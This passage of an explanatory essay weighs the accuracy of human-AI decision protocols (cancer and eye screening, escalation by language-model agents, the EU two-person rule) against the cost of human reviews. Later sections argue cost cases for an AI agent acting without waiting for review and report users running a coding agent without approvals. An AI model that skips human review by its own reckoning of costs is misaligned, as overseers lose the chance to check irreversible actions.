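The AI labelled 57% of scans as normal. It also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists when they had called a highly suspicious scan normal. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were about the same.

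Those rates depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, but radiologists had used the AI more often on scans that it labelled normal, so the two groups were not directly comparable. The adjustment is reasonable and the result held in several checks, but a randomised trial would have made it unnecessary.

The safety net used radiologists' time very efficiently. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, whereas an extra human reader in ScreenTrustCAD needed thousands of readings per cancer. The other radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway, so the number of alerts per additional cancer is probably higher than 11, but it is still far lower than the number of readings. The alert also came after the radiologist had made an independent judgment, much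 as in the human-first protocol.

PRAIM's data also show what would happen if nobody read the scans that the AI labelled normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 such scans in the AI group. Finding them took about 310,000 readings and 8,032 arbitrations, and 1,905 women were called back for tests. If these scans had gone unread, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%. Arbitrations would have been 19% lower and recalls 15% lower.

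The filter would save less time than the number of scans suggests, because the cleared scans are the quick ones. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. Clearing 59% of the scans would therefore save about 46% of the reading time, before counting the arbitrations it avoids. (The difference in seconds doesn't show that the AI makes people faster. Easy scans are quicker to read with or without a label.)

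The 20 also exclude any cancers that radiologists may have missed in the scans labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues report detection and recall rates but not interval cancers, so PRAIM gives weaker evidence of safety than MASAI.

Britain's GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), compared several of these arrangements in the same screening service. Adding AI as an extra reader found more cancers but increased workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. A modelled triage protocol would have cut workload by 44% but would have missed one cancer that ordinary double reading found. A more cautious version would have cut workload by 37% and recalls by 12.2% without missing any.

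### When the AI reads first and a person decides

The order of readers and the AI's threshold can also turn a gain into a loss. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision, with no arbitration.

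| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's own accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Cancers found, final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Healthy cases cleared, final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers cut the AI's deficit from more than 10 points to about 4. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did, and at that threshold it raised many more false alarms. A different threshold could have changed the result.

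Second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of colleagues. For the same first-reader accuracy, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. Second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they were told who the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they were not. Many of the corrections were easy. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless lumps. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

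This is a good reason not to put a weak AI first, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in a screening programme, and readers who see cancer that often may treat a suspicious mark differently. One person also had the final say on every scan, so the setup was closer to using AI as an advisor than to double reading with arbitration.

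### A check from eye screening

Double reading is also common in screening for eye disease. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated the tie-break protocol on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. The protocol needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 for a three-human vote.

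Accuracy did not change significantly for two of the three diseases, diabetic retinopathy and blocked retinal veins. The specialists often disagreed about the third, age-related macular degeneration. The protocol found between 84% and 95% of cases of this disease, depending on which two specialists took part, while the three-specialist version found 85%. The three-specialist version raised fewer false alarms, but the comparison favoured it because the same three specialists had helped set the correct answers.

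Counting readings can understate the work involved. When photographs were checked for blocked retinal veins, the specialists disagreed with each other on at most 0.3% of them, while the AI and a specialist disagreed on 7.3%, nearly always because the AI raised a false alarm. Baek and colleagues count each arbitration as one ordinary reading, which gives a saving of 46%. If each arbitration took five times as long, the saving would be about 32%.

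## How accuracy and efficiency can be put in one score

No combined score is needed when one protocol is more accurate than another and also uses fewer queries. In the running example, humans are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are uncorrelated. The tie-break protocol is then 91.2% accurate with 1.29 queries per case, compared with 89.6% and 2.32 for the three-human vote.

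Changing the order of the judges can also save queries without reducing accuracy. In the eye-screening simulation by Baek and colleagues, the final answer was always the majority among the AI and two specialists, whichever specialist read first. When screening for age-related macular degeneration, the AI disagreed with individual specialists on 6.8% to 11.2% of photographs. If the specialists at the two ends of that range work together, letting the one who agrees more with the AI read first saves about 44 readings per 1,000 photographs compared with the opposite order.

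The tie-break protocol is harder to compare with a single human, who makes more errors (200 per 1,000 cases against 88) but uses fewer queries (1,000 against 1,290). Every score below that ranks the two gives errors a weight relative to queries, though in some formulas that weight is implicit.

### Scoring only the errors

Many studies leave the number of judgments out of the score. Papale and colleagues, who studied nine rules for combining radiologists with an AI, call a rule superior if it beats unaided clinicians on at least two of three measures: accuracy, sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared). A rule that needs three judges therefore gets no penalty when compared with a clinician working alone.

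The test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose 90% of X-rays show no fracture, and clinicians are right 80% of the time both for patients with fractures and for those without. A rule that always answers "normal" has 90% accuracy and 100% specificity, so it counts as superior even though it misses every fracture. Cabitza reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50% for this rule. Balanced accuracy is a better measure of errors, but it doesn't include the number of judgments either.

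### Efficiency as a reciprocal

Cabitza and colleagues define a protocol's complexity as the number of human decisions it needs to reach an acceptable accuracy, and efficiency as the reciprocal of complexity. For one case, this gives

efficiency = 1 / queries per case

One human has an efficiency of 1, the tie-break protocol 0.775 and the three-human vote 0.431. Efficiency scores can be compared fairly only between protocols with the same accuracy. In the ECG study by Cabitza and colleagues, doctors without AI and doctors who saw the AI's answer at once both used one judgment per case, so both have an efficiency of 1. But the first group was right 54% of the time and the second 82%.

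The reciprocal also gives equal savings very different values. Going from 2.3 queries per case to 2.1 saves 200 queries per 1,000 cases and raises efficiency from 0.43 to 0.48. Going from 0.3 to 0.1 also saves 200 queries but raises efficiency from 3.3 to 10.

If the AI decides alone, the number of queries is zero and the formula divides by zero. Cabitza and colleagues avoid this by rating efficiency on a qualitative scale, separately from accuracy. AI alone gets the top efficiency rating.

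### Harmonic means

A harmonic mean combines two scores and is low if either of them is low. Researchers often use one to combine precision and recall, as in the Ask-F1 score for AI agents. For accuracy a and efficiency e, the version with equal weights is

harmonic mean = 2ae / (a + e)

A more general version, the F-score, has a setting β that favours accuracy when it is above 1:

F = (1 + β²)ae / (β²e + a)

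Here are the results for the three protocols:

| | One human | Three-human vote | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.912 |
| Efficiency (1/queries per case) | 1.000 | 0.431 | 0.775 |
| Harmonic mean, equal weights | 0.889 | 0.582 | 0.838 |
| F-score, β = 2 | 0.833 | 0.737 | 0.881 |

One human scores higher when accuracy and efficiency have equal weights, and the tie-break protocol scores higher when β = 2. The order changes at a β of about 1.37, a value that hospital managers would find hard to interpret.

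It is possible to work out the price of an error that each β implies. If q is the number of queries per case, replacing e with 1/q turns the F-score into

1/F = (q + β²/a) / (1 + β²)

The protocol with the lowest q + β²/a therefore wins. For two protocols with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the more accurate one wins if it uses fewer than β²/(a₁a₂) extra queries per error avoided. The limit for comparing the tie-break protocol with one human is 1.4 queries with equal weights and 5.5 with β = 2. The tie-break protocol uses 2.6 extra queries per error avoided, so it loses with equal weights and wins with β = 2. Equal weights make an error worth less than one and a half human judgments here, so they are not a neutral choice.

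For AI alone, the rearranged formula with equal weights gives a score of 2a. An AI that is right 85% of the time would score 1.70, and a coin flip on yes-or-no cases would score 1.00, higher than the single human's 0.889. Defining efficiency as 1/(1 + q) avoids the division by zero and keeps scores below 1. But this adds the same amount to 1/F for every protocol, so the ranking stays the same, with the coin flip still above the human.

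### Weighted sums

A weighted sum is simpler. Jakubik, Weber and colleagues use one to evaluate a system that sends unfamiliar images to a person, in *Improving the Efficiency of Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (2023):

utility = α × accuracy − β × human effort

Human effort is the share of cases that a person classifies. The paper sets α to 1 and β to 0.5, so one error counts as much as two human reviews. This β is unrelated to the one in the F-score. The formula still works when there are no queries, and every query saved counts equally.

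Using queries per case as human effort gives these scores for the running example:

| Price of an error | β | One human | Three-human vote | Tie-break | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 queries | 0.5 | 0.300 | −0.264 | 0.267 | 0.850 |
| 4 queries | 0.25 | 0.550 | 0.316 | 0.590 | 0.850 |
| 20 queries | 0.05 | 0.750 | 0.780 | 0.848 | 0.850 |
| 100 queries | 0.01 | 0.790 | 0.873 | 0.899 | 0.850 |

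The ranking here also depends on how many queries count as one error, but readers can see that number and object to it. If two queries count as one error, a person who judges every case and is never wrong scores 0.5, the same as flipping a coin for every yes-or-no case. That rate may be reasonable for sorting pictures of clothes but would be absurd for cancer screening.

A single score can also leave out human work. The system built by Jakubik and colleagues trains extra models on the human's answers to take over kinds of images that the main model wasn't trained to classify. At the start, a simulated human classified 73% of all images and the system was right on 75%, for a utility of 0.39. After 30 rounds of learning, the best version was right on 92% with no human help, for a utility of 0.92. But they measured this on a separate set of images after the learning was over, so the score excludes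 the human answers used to train the extra models.

The starting score of 0.39 also doesn't show where the errors were. The simulated human was never wrong, so the figures imply that the main model misclassified nearly all of the 27% of images it kept. The obvious remedy would be to send that model fewer unfamiliar images, but nobody could tell this from the score.

Baek and colleagues also report *net benefit*, a weighted sum that can count a missed disease and a false alarm differently:

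net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of cases

Here t is the probability of disease at which further action is just worthwhile. If t is 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one correctly detected case. For macular degeneration, the tie-break protocol had a higher net benefit than the three-specialist version when t was low. Net benefit doesn't include reading time, but a hospital could subtract an amount for each reading, just as net benefit does for each false alarm.

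### Accuracy gained per unit of cost

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that complementarity is a yes-or-no label. A combination that barely beats the human and the AI gets the same label as one that halves the errors, whatever each costs. They propose measuring the gain and comparing it with the cost:

gain Δ = error rate of the human or the AI alone, whichever is lower − error rate of the combination

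net gain = Δ − λc

Here c is the amount of resources the combination uses, and λ is the smallest gain per unit of c that the institution will accept. The combination is efficient if Δ/c is greater than λ. When c is measured in queries per case, λ serves the same purpose as β in the weighted sum.

In the running example, the error rate is 15% for the AI alone and 8.8% for the tie-break protocol, so the gain is 0.062. Dividing this gain by 1.29 queries gives about 0.048 errors avoided per query. The protocol is therefore efficient if the institution would use about 21 or more queries to avoid one error.

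When the human is a better judge than the AI, the score should count only the queries a protocol uses beyond the one a single human would use. If the AI were right only 75% of the time, the tie-break protocol would be right 88% of the time, use 1.35 queries per case and avoid 0.08 errors per case compared with one human. Dividing by the 0.35 extra queries gives 0.23 errors avoided per query. Dividing by all 1.35 gives 0.06, which would lead an institution with a λ of 0.1 to wrongly reject the protocol.

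A high ratio doesn't make a protocol the best choice, either. In the earlier selective deferral example, sending the 300 most doubtful cases to one human avoided 55 errors compared with AI alone, or 0.18 per query. Using the tie-break protocol on those cases avoided 66 errors with 429 queries, or 0.15 per query. If avoiding an error is worth 20 queries, the tie-break protocol has the higher net gain, equivalent to 891 queries rather than 800, despite its lower ratio. The ratio is useful for deciding whether a protocol avoids enough errors to justify its queries, and net gain is useful for choosing between protocols.

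Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to report λ, explain how they chose it and review it regularly. They suggest that hospitals would tend to have a high λ because expert time is expensive. But errors in hospitals are also serious, which is a reason for a low λ, so a hospital's λ could be high or low.

Their measure is also not useful when the human-AI combination fails to outperform the AI alone, as in all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets. An organisation that must keep a person involved would have to compare only the protocols it is allowed to use.

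### Risk-coverage curves

Some scores measure an AI's performance at many confidence cutoffs instead of one. A risk-coverage curve plots the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps against the share it keeps. The area under the curve averages that error rate over every level of coverage, and a smaller area is supposed to mean that the AI's confidence is more useful.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, point out that this curve leaves out what happens to the cases the AI abstains on. If the AI is less accurate when it is less confident, every extra abstention makes its remaining answers look better. Judged by the curve alone, the AI should abstain on everything. An organisation that averaged the curve over only the coverage levels it planned to use could always improve its score by planning to abstain more.

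They add the human's errors:

joint error rate = AI's errors on the cases it keeps + human's errors on the cases it passes on

with both counted as shares of all cases. In the selective deferral example, the AI has a 5% chance of error on 700 cases, 35% on 200 and 45% on 100, and the human is wrong on 20% of any group:

| Coverage | AI's error rate on the cases it keeps | AI and human errors per 1,000 cases | Queries |
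|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.0% | 150 | 0 |
| 90% | 11.7% | 125 | 100 |
| 70% | 5.0% | 95 | 300 |
| 40% | 5.0% | 140 | 600 |
| 0% | No answers | 200 | 1,000 |

The AI's own error rate never rises as coverage falls, so that rate alone gives no reason to stop abstaining. The total number of errors is lowest at 70% coverage. Below that, the AI hands the human cases that the AI handles better.

Konuk and colleagues tested this on ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors' assessments of each patient. They found a similar best level of human involvement, beyond which asking doctors about more patients made the results worse. For scans from types of machine not in the AI's training data, doctors and AI together scored about 4% higher than either alone, and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. The score was F1, which measures precision and recall but not efficiency.

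They also propose a partial area, which covers only realistic levels of coverage, such as 50% to 100%. This is an improvement, but it still averages over cutoffs, and a hospital has to choose one. Two of their methods had almost the same partial area on scans from familiar hospitals, equivalent to average F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.78. One did best when doctors saw 5% of patients and the other when they saw 40%, an eightfold difference in the doctors' work that comparing the areas alone would not reveal.

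The full joint curve shows that difference if coverage is a good guide to workload. Coverage is not a good guide in another protocol that Konuk and colleagues tested, where one doctor sees every patient and an expert settles the disagreements. That protocol requires at least one query per case, even at 95% coverage.

### A fixed error limit

An organisation can avoid pricing errors by setting a limit on them, as Zhang and colleagues do with CARE:

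minimise queries per case, subject to error rate ≤ limit

In the running example, a 15% limit selects AI alone, which uses no queries. A 10% limit selects the tie-break protocol, and no protocol meets a 5% limit.

This method suits an organisation with a real limit, such as one in a contract or a safety standard. If the limit is only a round number, the method can lead to odd choices, because it ignores differences in errors below the limit and accepts any number of extra queries to get under it. The three-human vote fails a 10% limit by 4 errors per 1,000 cases. A protocol with 99 errors and 1,280 queries would beat the tie-break protocol, which makes 11 fewer errors (88) with only ten more queries (1,290).

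The limit also has to cover the reviewers' errors. If it covers only the AI's mistakes, as in CARE's experiments, a method could meet it by sending more cases to reviewers, whose own mistakes would not be counted. The ordinary risk-coverage curve has the same fault.

A hospital with a fixed number of radiologists can turn the rule round and minimise errors for a given number of queries.

### What to count as a cost

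All of these scores depend on what goes into the cost, and researchers count different things:

| Unit of cost | Used by | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments per case | Berger and colleagues; Baek and colleagues | Differences in time and pay |
| Share of test cases a human classifies | Jakubik and colleagues | Human answers used in training |
| All human answers, including those used in training | Zhang and colleagues | Time per answer, computing |
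| Minutes, staff-hours or money | Ferrario and colleagues | Whatever the institution doesn't measure |

Counting the time each judgment takes can reverse the ranking of two protocols. With β = 2, the tie-break protocol has a higher F-score than one human if every judgment takes equally long, but a lower one if settling a disagreement takes more than about 2.1 times as long as a first judgment. The estimates for arbitration in breast screening are all well above this ratio. Counting money can also reverse the ranking if the tie-breaker is a senior doctor who costs more per minute.

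Delay is a separate loss of efficiency, because a case can wait a week for a judgment that takes ten minutes. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who uses an AI tool to help compare voices on recordings. The two usually agree, and working together improves accuracy only slightly. But each extra round of checking uses the examiner's scarce time, needs documentation that will stand up in court, and can delay investigations and hearings. Averages can hide such delays. An average of 1.29 queries per case means that 29% of cases have to wait for a second person.

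Computing usually costs much less than expert time, but using AI alone still costs something even though it uses no queries. Zhang and colleagues separate the two costs. CARE's most exact safety check works through many possible orders of past cases, so they run it only at intervals and use a faster version in between.

### Which scores can inform a decision

A score can inform a decision if it uses a price or limit that the organisation has chosen and the costs it actually pays. Weighted sums, net gain and fixed error limits can all do this. A joint risk-coverage curve also helps, because it shows the errors at each cutoff without fixing the choice of cutoff. Reciprocal efficiency, harmonic means, areas under curves and weighted sums with weights from someone else's study can only rank protocols.

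Researchers can't know how many queries an error is worth to every organisation, but they can publish errors and queries separately and report the values at which each protocol is best. In the running example, if the AI may not decide alone, one human is best when an error is worth less than 2.6 queries, and the tie-break protocol is best above that. If the AI may decide alone, doing so is the best of the four protocols up to about 21 queries per error, and the tie-break protocol is best beyond that. The three-human vote is not best at any value.

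## When another judgment is worth its cost

An extra judgment is worth making if the errors it prevents would have cost more than the judgment does. For a switch from one protocol to another, this means

fall in error rate × cost of an error > extra queries per case × cost of a query

Rearranging gives the break-even ratio, which is how many times costlier than a query an error must be for the switch to pay:

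break-even ratio = extra queries per case / fall in error rate

In the running example, switching from one human to the tie-break protocol takes 0.29 extra queries per case and lowers the error rate by 0.112, which is about 2.6 extra queries for each error avoided. If a query costs $20, the switch saves money when an error costs more than about $52. For an organisation that now lets the AI decide alone, switching to the protocol takes 1.29 extra queries per case and lowers the error rate by 0.062, or about 21 extra queries for each error avoided, so an error would have to cost more than about $415.

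Berger and colleagues describe the same test in words and recommend it to organisations that use a single human. They give no such rule for organisations that could let the AI decide alone, where the ratio is eight times as high.

These ratios leave out the cost of running the AI. This doesn't affect the second comparison, because the AI judges every case either way. In the first, an AI that cost a twentieth of a query per case would raise the ratio from 2.6 to 3.0. Ferrario and colleagues also list training and monitoring among the costs of working with AI. If these cost as much as 5,000 queries a year and an error costs 5 queries, every 1,000 cases bring a net gain of 270 queries (560 from avoided errors, minus 290 for the extra judgments). The organisation would then need about 18,500 cases a year to break even.

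### Misses, false alarms and rare conditions

The basic rule gives every error the same cost. In the earlier melanoma example, where each human finds 80% of melanomas and wrongly flags 20% of benign lesions, the AI's threshold changes the mix of errors. For 1,000 lesions, 200 of them malignant, the tie-break protocol gives these results:

| | Usual threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 18 | 11 |
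| False alarms | 70 | 134 |
| Queries | 1,290 | 1,398 |

Before rounding, the lower threshold results in 6.4 more melanomas found, 64 more false alarms and 108 more queries. It is therefore worthwhile if missing a melanoma is worse than 10 false alarms plus 17 queries. If each false alarm leads to a biopsy that is as bad as 5 queries, a miss has to be worse than 67 queries. An investor may want a higher threshold, since Berger and colleagues cite investment as a field where false positives can be the costly error.

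If only 10 of the 1,000 lesions were malignant and everyone's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, switching from one human to the tie-break protocol at the usual threshold would still take 290 extra queries, but it would find about 1 more melanoma instead of 22. If only missed cancers mattered, the break-even ratio would rise from 13 to about 260.

But the switch also prevents 111 false alarms. If preventing a false alarm is worth more than 2.6 queries, the switch is worthwhile even if finding the extra melanoma is worth nothing. When a condition is rare, the best reason for a second opinion may be that it spares healthy people from treatment.

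### Correlated errors

Correlation affects the two break-even ratios very differently. The table uses the same accuracies and the same model of correlated errors as before:

| Kappa, first human and AI | Kappa, two humans | Ratio, starting from one human | Ratio, starting from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.8 | Never pays |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 | Never pays |

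An organisation with a single human does not need to worry much about correlation. When judgments are correlated, the protocol corrects fewer errors, but it also uses the second human less often, so the ratio stays below 5. An organisation that could use the AI alone needs to measure the correlation first, because in the last two rows no cost of error would justify asking people.

### When waiting does harm

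People often say that high-stakes decisions need more human review. That is true if the decision can wait. Suppose the AI has a chance q of being wrong, the reviewer a chance r, an error costs L and a review costs c. Suppose also that waiting for the reviewer adds d to the chance of the same harm. Chow's rule for fallible reviewers then becomes

(q − r − d) × L > c

In two example decisions, an error costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer 2%. In the first, an AI agent is about to move containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory. An accident can't be undone, but the containers can stay where they are for an hour, so the cost of delay, d, is zero. A review costs 1 and reduces the expected cost of error by 30, so the agent should ask for one.

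In the second, an agent is responding to a fire, and waiting for a person adds 4 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The bracket is now −1%, so the agent should act. Higher stakes (a larger L) strengthen the case for acting, because L also multiplies the harm from waiting.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed nearly a million actions by AI agents, includes both kinds of task. On a scale from 1 to 10, agents moving reactive chemicals scored 2.9 for independence, and those responding to fire emergencies scored 5.2. This order fits the formula, but an AI model assigned the scores, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

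Review before acting is worth much less if a mistake is easy to undo. In the chemicals example, if undoing the error takes as much effort as 50 reviews instead of 1,000, checking first saves the equivalent of only 1.5 reviews. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions it studied were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. People using its coding agent seem to adjust to this as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be saving time by watching for trouble instead of approving each step, but the study doesn't show whether they catch as many mistakes.

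### When reviewers are busy

When other cases are waiting, a review costs more than the reviewer's wage. Suppose a review costs $20 in wages and takes ten minutes, and six other cases are in the queue. Each of them waits ten minutes longer, adding an hour of waiting in total. If an hour's wait does $30 of harm, the review costs $50. If an error costs $1,000, the review is worth its cost only if the reviewer is at least 5 percentage points more likely to be right than the AI, compared with 2 points if wages were the only cost.

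If the number of reviews is fixed, reviewing one case means giving up the benefit of reviewing another. In the earlier selective deferral example, the AI is wrong on 45% of the 100 hardest cases and 35% of the next 200, while the human is wrong on 20% of both groups. A human with time for 100 reviews should spend them all on the hardest group, where each review avoids 0.25 errors on average. One more review would avoid 0.15 errors, which is worth $150 if an error costs $1,000. The organisation should therefore pay for up to 200 more reviews at $20 each, but no more than that, because the human does worse than the AI on the remaining 700 cases.

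More review can let more harm through. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), checking every action was less safe than checking about two thirds of them, because the simulation assumed that reviewers become fatigued.

### When a company's AI agent should ask

Companies usually call deferral to a person *escalation*. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly rate, and compares it with the cost of an undetected error. For example, a moderator who earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each post costs $1 per post. If a wrong decision costs $20, Chow's cutoff is $1/$20, or a 5% chance of error.

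An AI agent will act as if it is weighing wrong decisions against the burden of escalating, even when nobody has told it how to weigh them. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight language models to make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. They told each model how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, then let it act on its prediction or escalate. From the answers, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

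Under Chow's basic rule, a model should act when its accuracy is above 1 − c/L, so each estimated threshold implies a price:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
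| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite price |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite price |

The two GPT-5 models come from the same company, but one acts as if it weights errors about five times as heavily as the other does. A business that replaced one with the other could change its staffing needs and error rate without intending to. The figures over 100% come from extending a straight line beyond the data, so they show only that the two models with those figures escalate very readily.

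The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left out the accuracy information, the models' behaviour implied overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments, although it looked well calibrated on average.

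Telling a model how much worse an error is than a review helps it decide when to escalate, if it also reasons about that ratio. When an error counted four times as much as a review, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62% of the time. Stating the ratio raised this to 64%, extended reasoning alone left it at 62%, and the two together raised it to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, the two together raised it from 65% to 87%.

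Training Qwen3.5-9B to work through the calculation brought it to almost 100%, even on film preferences, which were not in its training. Without the accuracy information, it fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to do the calculation, but in most real jobs the difficult part is knowing what accuracy figures to use.

An agent can also escalate before it has finished a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can hand its work to a more reliable senior one. The junior should escalate when its chance of success is below

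senior's chance of success − cost of escalating/L + cost of finishing the task/L

Suppose the senior is right 95% of the time, escalating costs $50, an error costs $1,000 and the junior's remaining work costs $20. Escalating then costs less on average if the junior's chance of being right is below 92%. Once the work is done, the cutoff falls to 90% because escalating no longer saves the $20. The formula leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding.

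### Buying a reliability target

Some companies may find it easier to name a required success rate than a price. *READY or Not* tests 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each agent, the researchers used half the questions to find the confidence cutoff that required the least human review to reach a target success rate of 76%, with a 5-point safety margin. They then checked that cutoff on the other half.

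| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of cases reviewed | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated success rate with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The agents are almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5's confidence is a better guide to its mistakes. Sonnet 5 needs about 2.3 reviews per error avoided, compared with about 3.9 for GPT-5.4. These figures are rough because the success rates with and without review come from different halves of the questions. No one carried out the reviews. The calculation uses an assumed reviewer accuracy of 90%, so the last row is useful to a company whose reviewers are less accurate.

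Across a range of targets, 95% of the cutoffs chosen with the safety margin passed the second check, compared with only 46% of those chosen without it. GLM-5.2 failed even with the margin. It needed review on just 10.9% of cases and had an estimated success rate of 76.2%, but that estimate was too uncertain to confirm that it met the target.

A company that picks the agent that meets a target with the fewest reviews can still choose the wrong one. MiniMax-M3 met the target with 33.9% of cases reviewed, against 61.9% for Qwen-3.7-Plus, but its estimated success rate was 80.9%, against Qwen's 87.4%. At these settings, Qwen takes about 4.3 extra reviews for each extra error it avoids, so it is the better choice if an error costs more than 4.3 reviews.

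### Prices and rules set by institutions

Health systems sometimes put an explicit price on health. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service, compares the cost of a treatment with the quality-adjusted life years it adds, each equivalent to one year in full health. If a health system pays up to £30,000 for one of these years, a missed melanoma takes half of one from a patient on average, and a reading costs £20, then avoiding a miss is worth up to £15,000, or 750 readings. This is far more than the 67 readings needed to justify the lower threshold in the melanoma example. The half-year figure is the least certain because the harm depends on how soon someone would find the melanoma anyway.

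Other institutions require extra judgments regardless of the calculation's result. The EU's AI Act does this for remote biometric identification. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* defines this as AI that identifies people, typically from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. A camera system that checks faces in a crowd against a watch list would count, but unlocking a phone with your face would not.

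Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organisation from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in *Recital 73* is that a wrong match can have serious consequences. The recital allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator, and says the requirement "should not pose unnecessary burden or delays".

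Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

As of December 2026, the rule is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026). Systems already in use by the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

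The two-person rule is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, since both people have to say yes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are right, and each person confirms 90% of the right matches and 10% of the wrong ones. One person would confirm 90 right matches and 90 wrong ones. A second person checking those 180 matches would confirm 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones. The second check therefore takes 180 queries, prevents 81 wrong identifications and loses 9 right ones. If the two errors are equally bad, the second check is worthwhile when avoiding one error is worth more than 2.5 queries.

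Real checkers may be fooled by the same lookalikes. If the second person confirmed half of the wrong matches that the first had confirmed, the ratio would be 5. That is still very low for a mistake that could get an innocent person arrested, so the extra checking is easy to justify. The exception is harder to defend because, although the police sometimes can't wait for a second person, a wrong match is also likely to do more harm when the police act on it than when a shop does.

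### Errors that people don't want to price

One objection to all these calculations is that some errors should not be given a price. A person wrongly arrested had no say in how much the police spent on checking and gets none of the money saved. Putting a figure on the arrest can also make it seem like an ordinary running cost, which the police may pay without trying to prevent the next wrongful arrest.

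The usual reply is that every review budget already implies how many queries an avoided error is worth. Suppose a hospital uses the tie-break protocol and considers a larger vote between the AI and up to four humans, which ends as soon as three of them agree. With the accuracies in the running example and uncorrelated errors, the larger vote would raise accuracy from 91.2% to 95.0% and queries per case from 1.29 to 2.59, or about 34 extra queries per error avoided. If the hospital chooses the tie-break protocol over one human but finds the larger vote too expensive, it is treating an avoided error as worth between 2.6 and 34 queries, even if nobody there has ever discussed the tradeoff.

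This reply is right that an error has a price, but it doesn't settle who should set it. The organisation that pays for the reviews has a reason to set the price too low when someone else suffers the harm. A legal minimum, such as two reviewers for every match, limits the organisation's choice.

There is a limit to how many checks a law should require. In the face-matching example with uncorrelated errors, a third person checking the remaining 90 matches would remove about 8 wrong ones and lose about 8 right ones. Requiring that third check would make sense only if removing one wrong match were worth losing one right match and making about 11 more queries.
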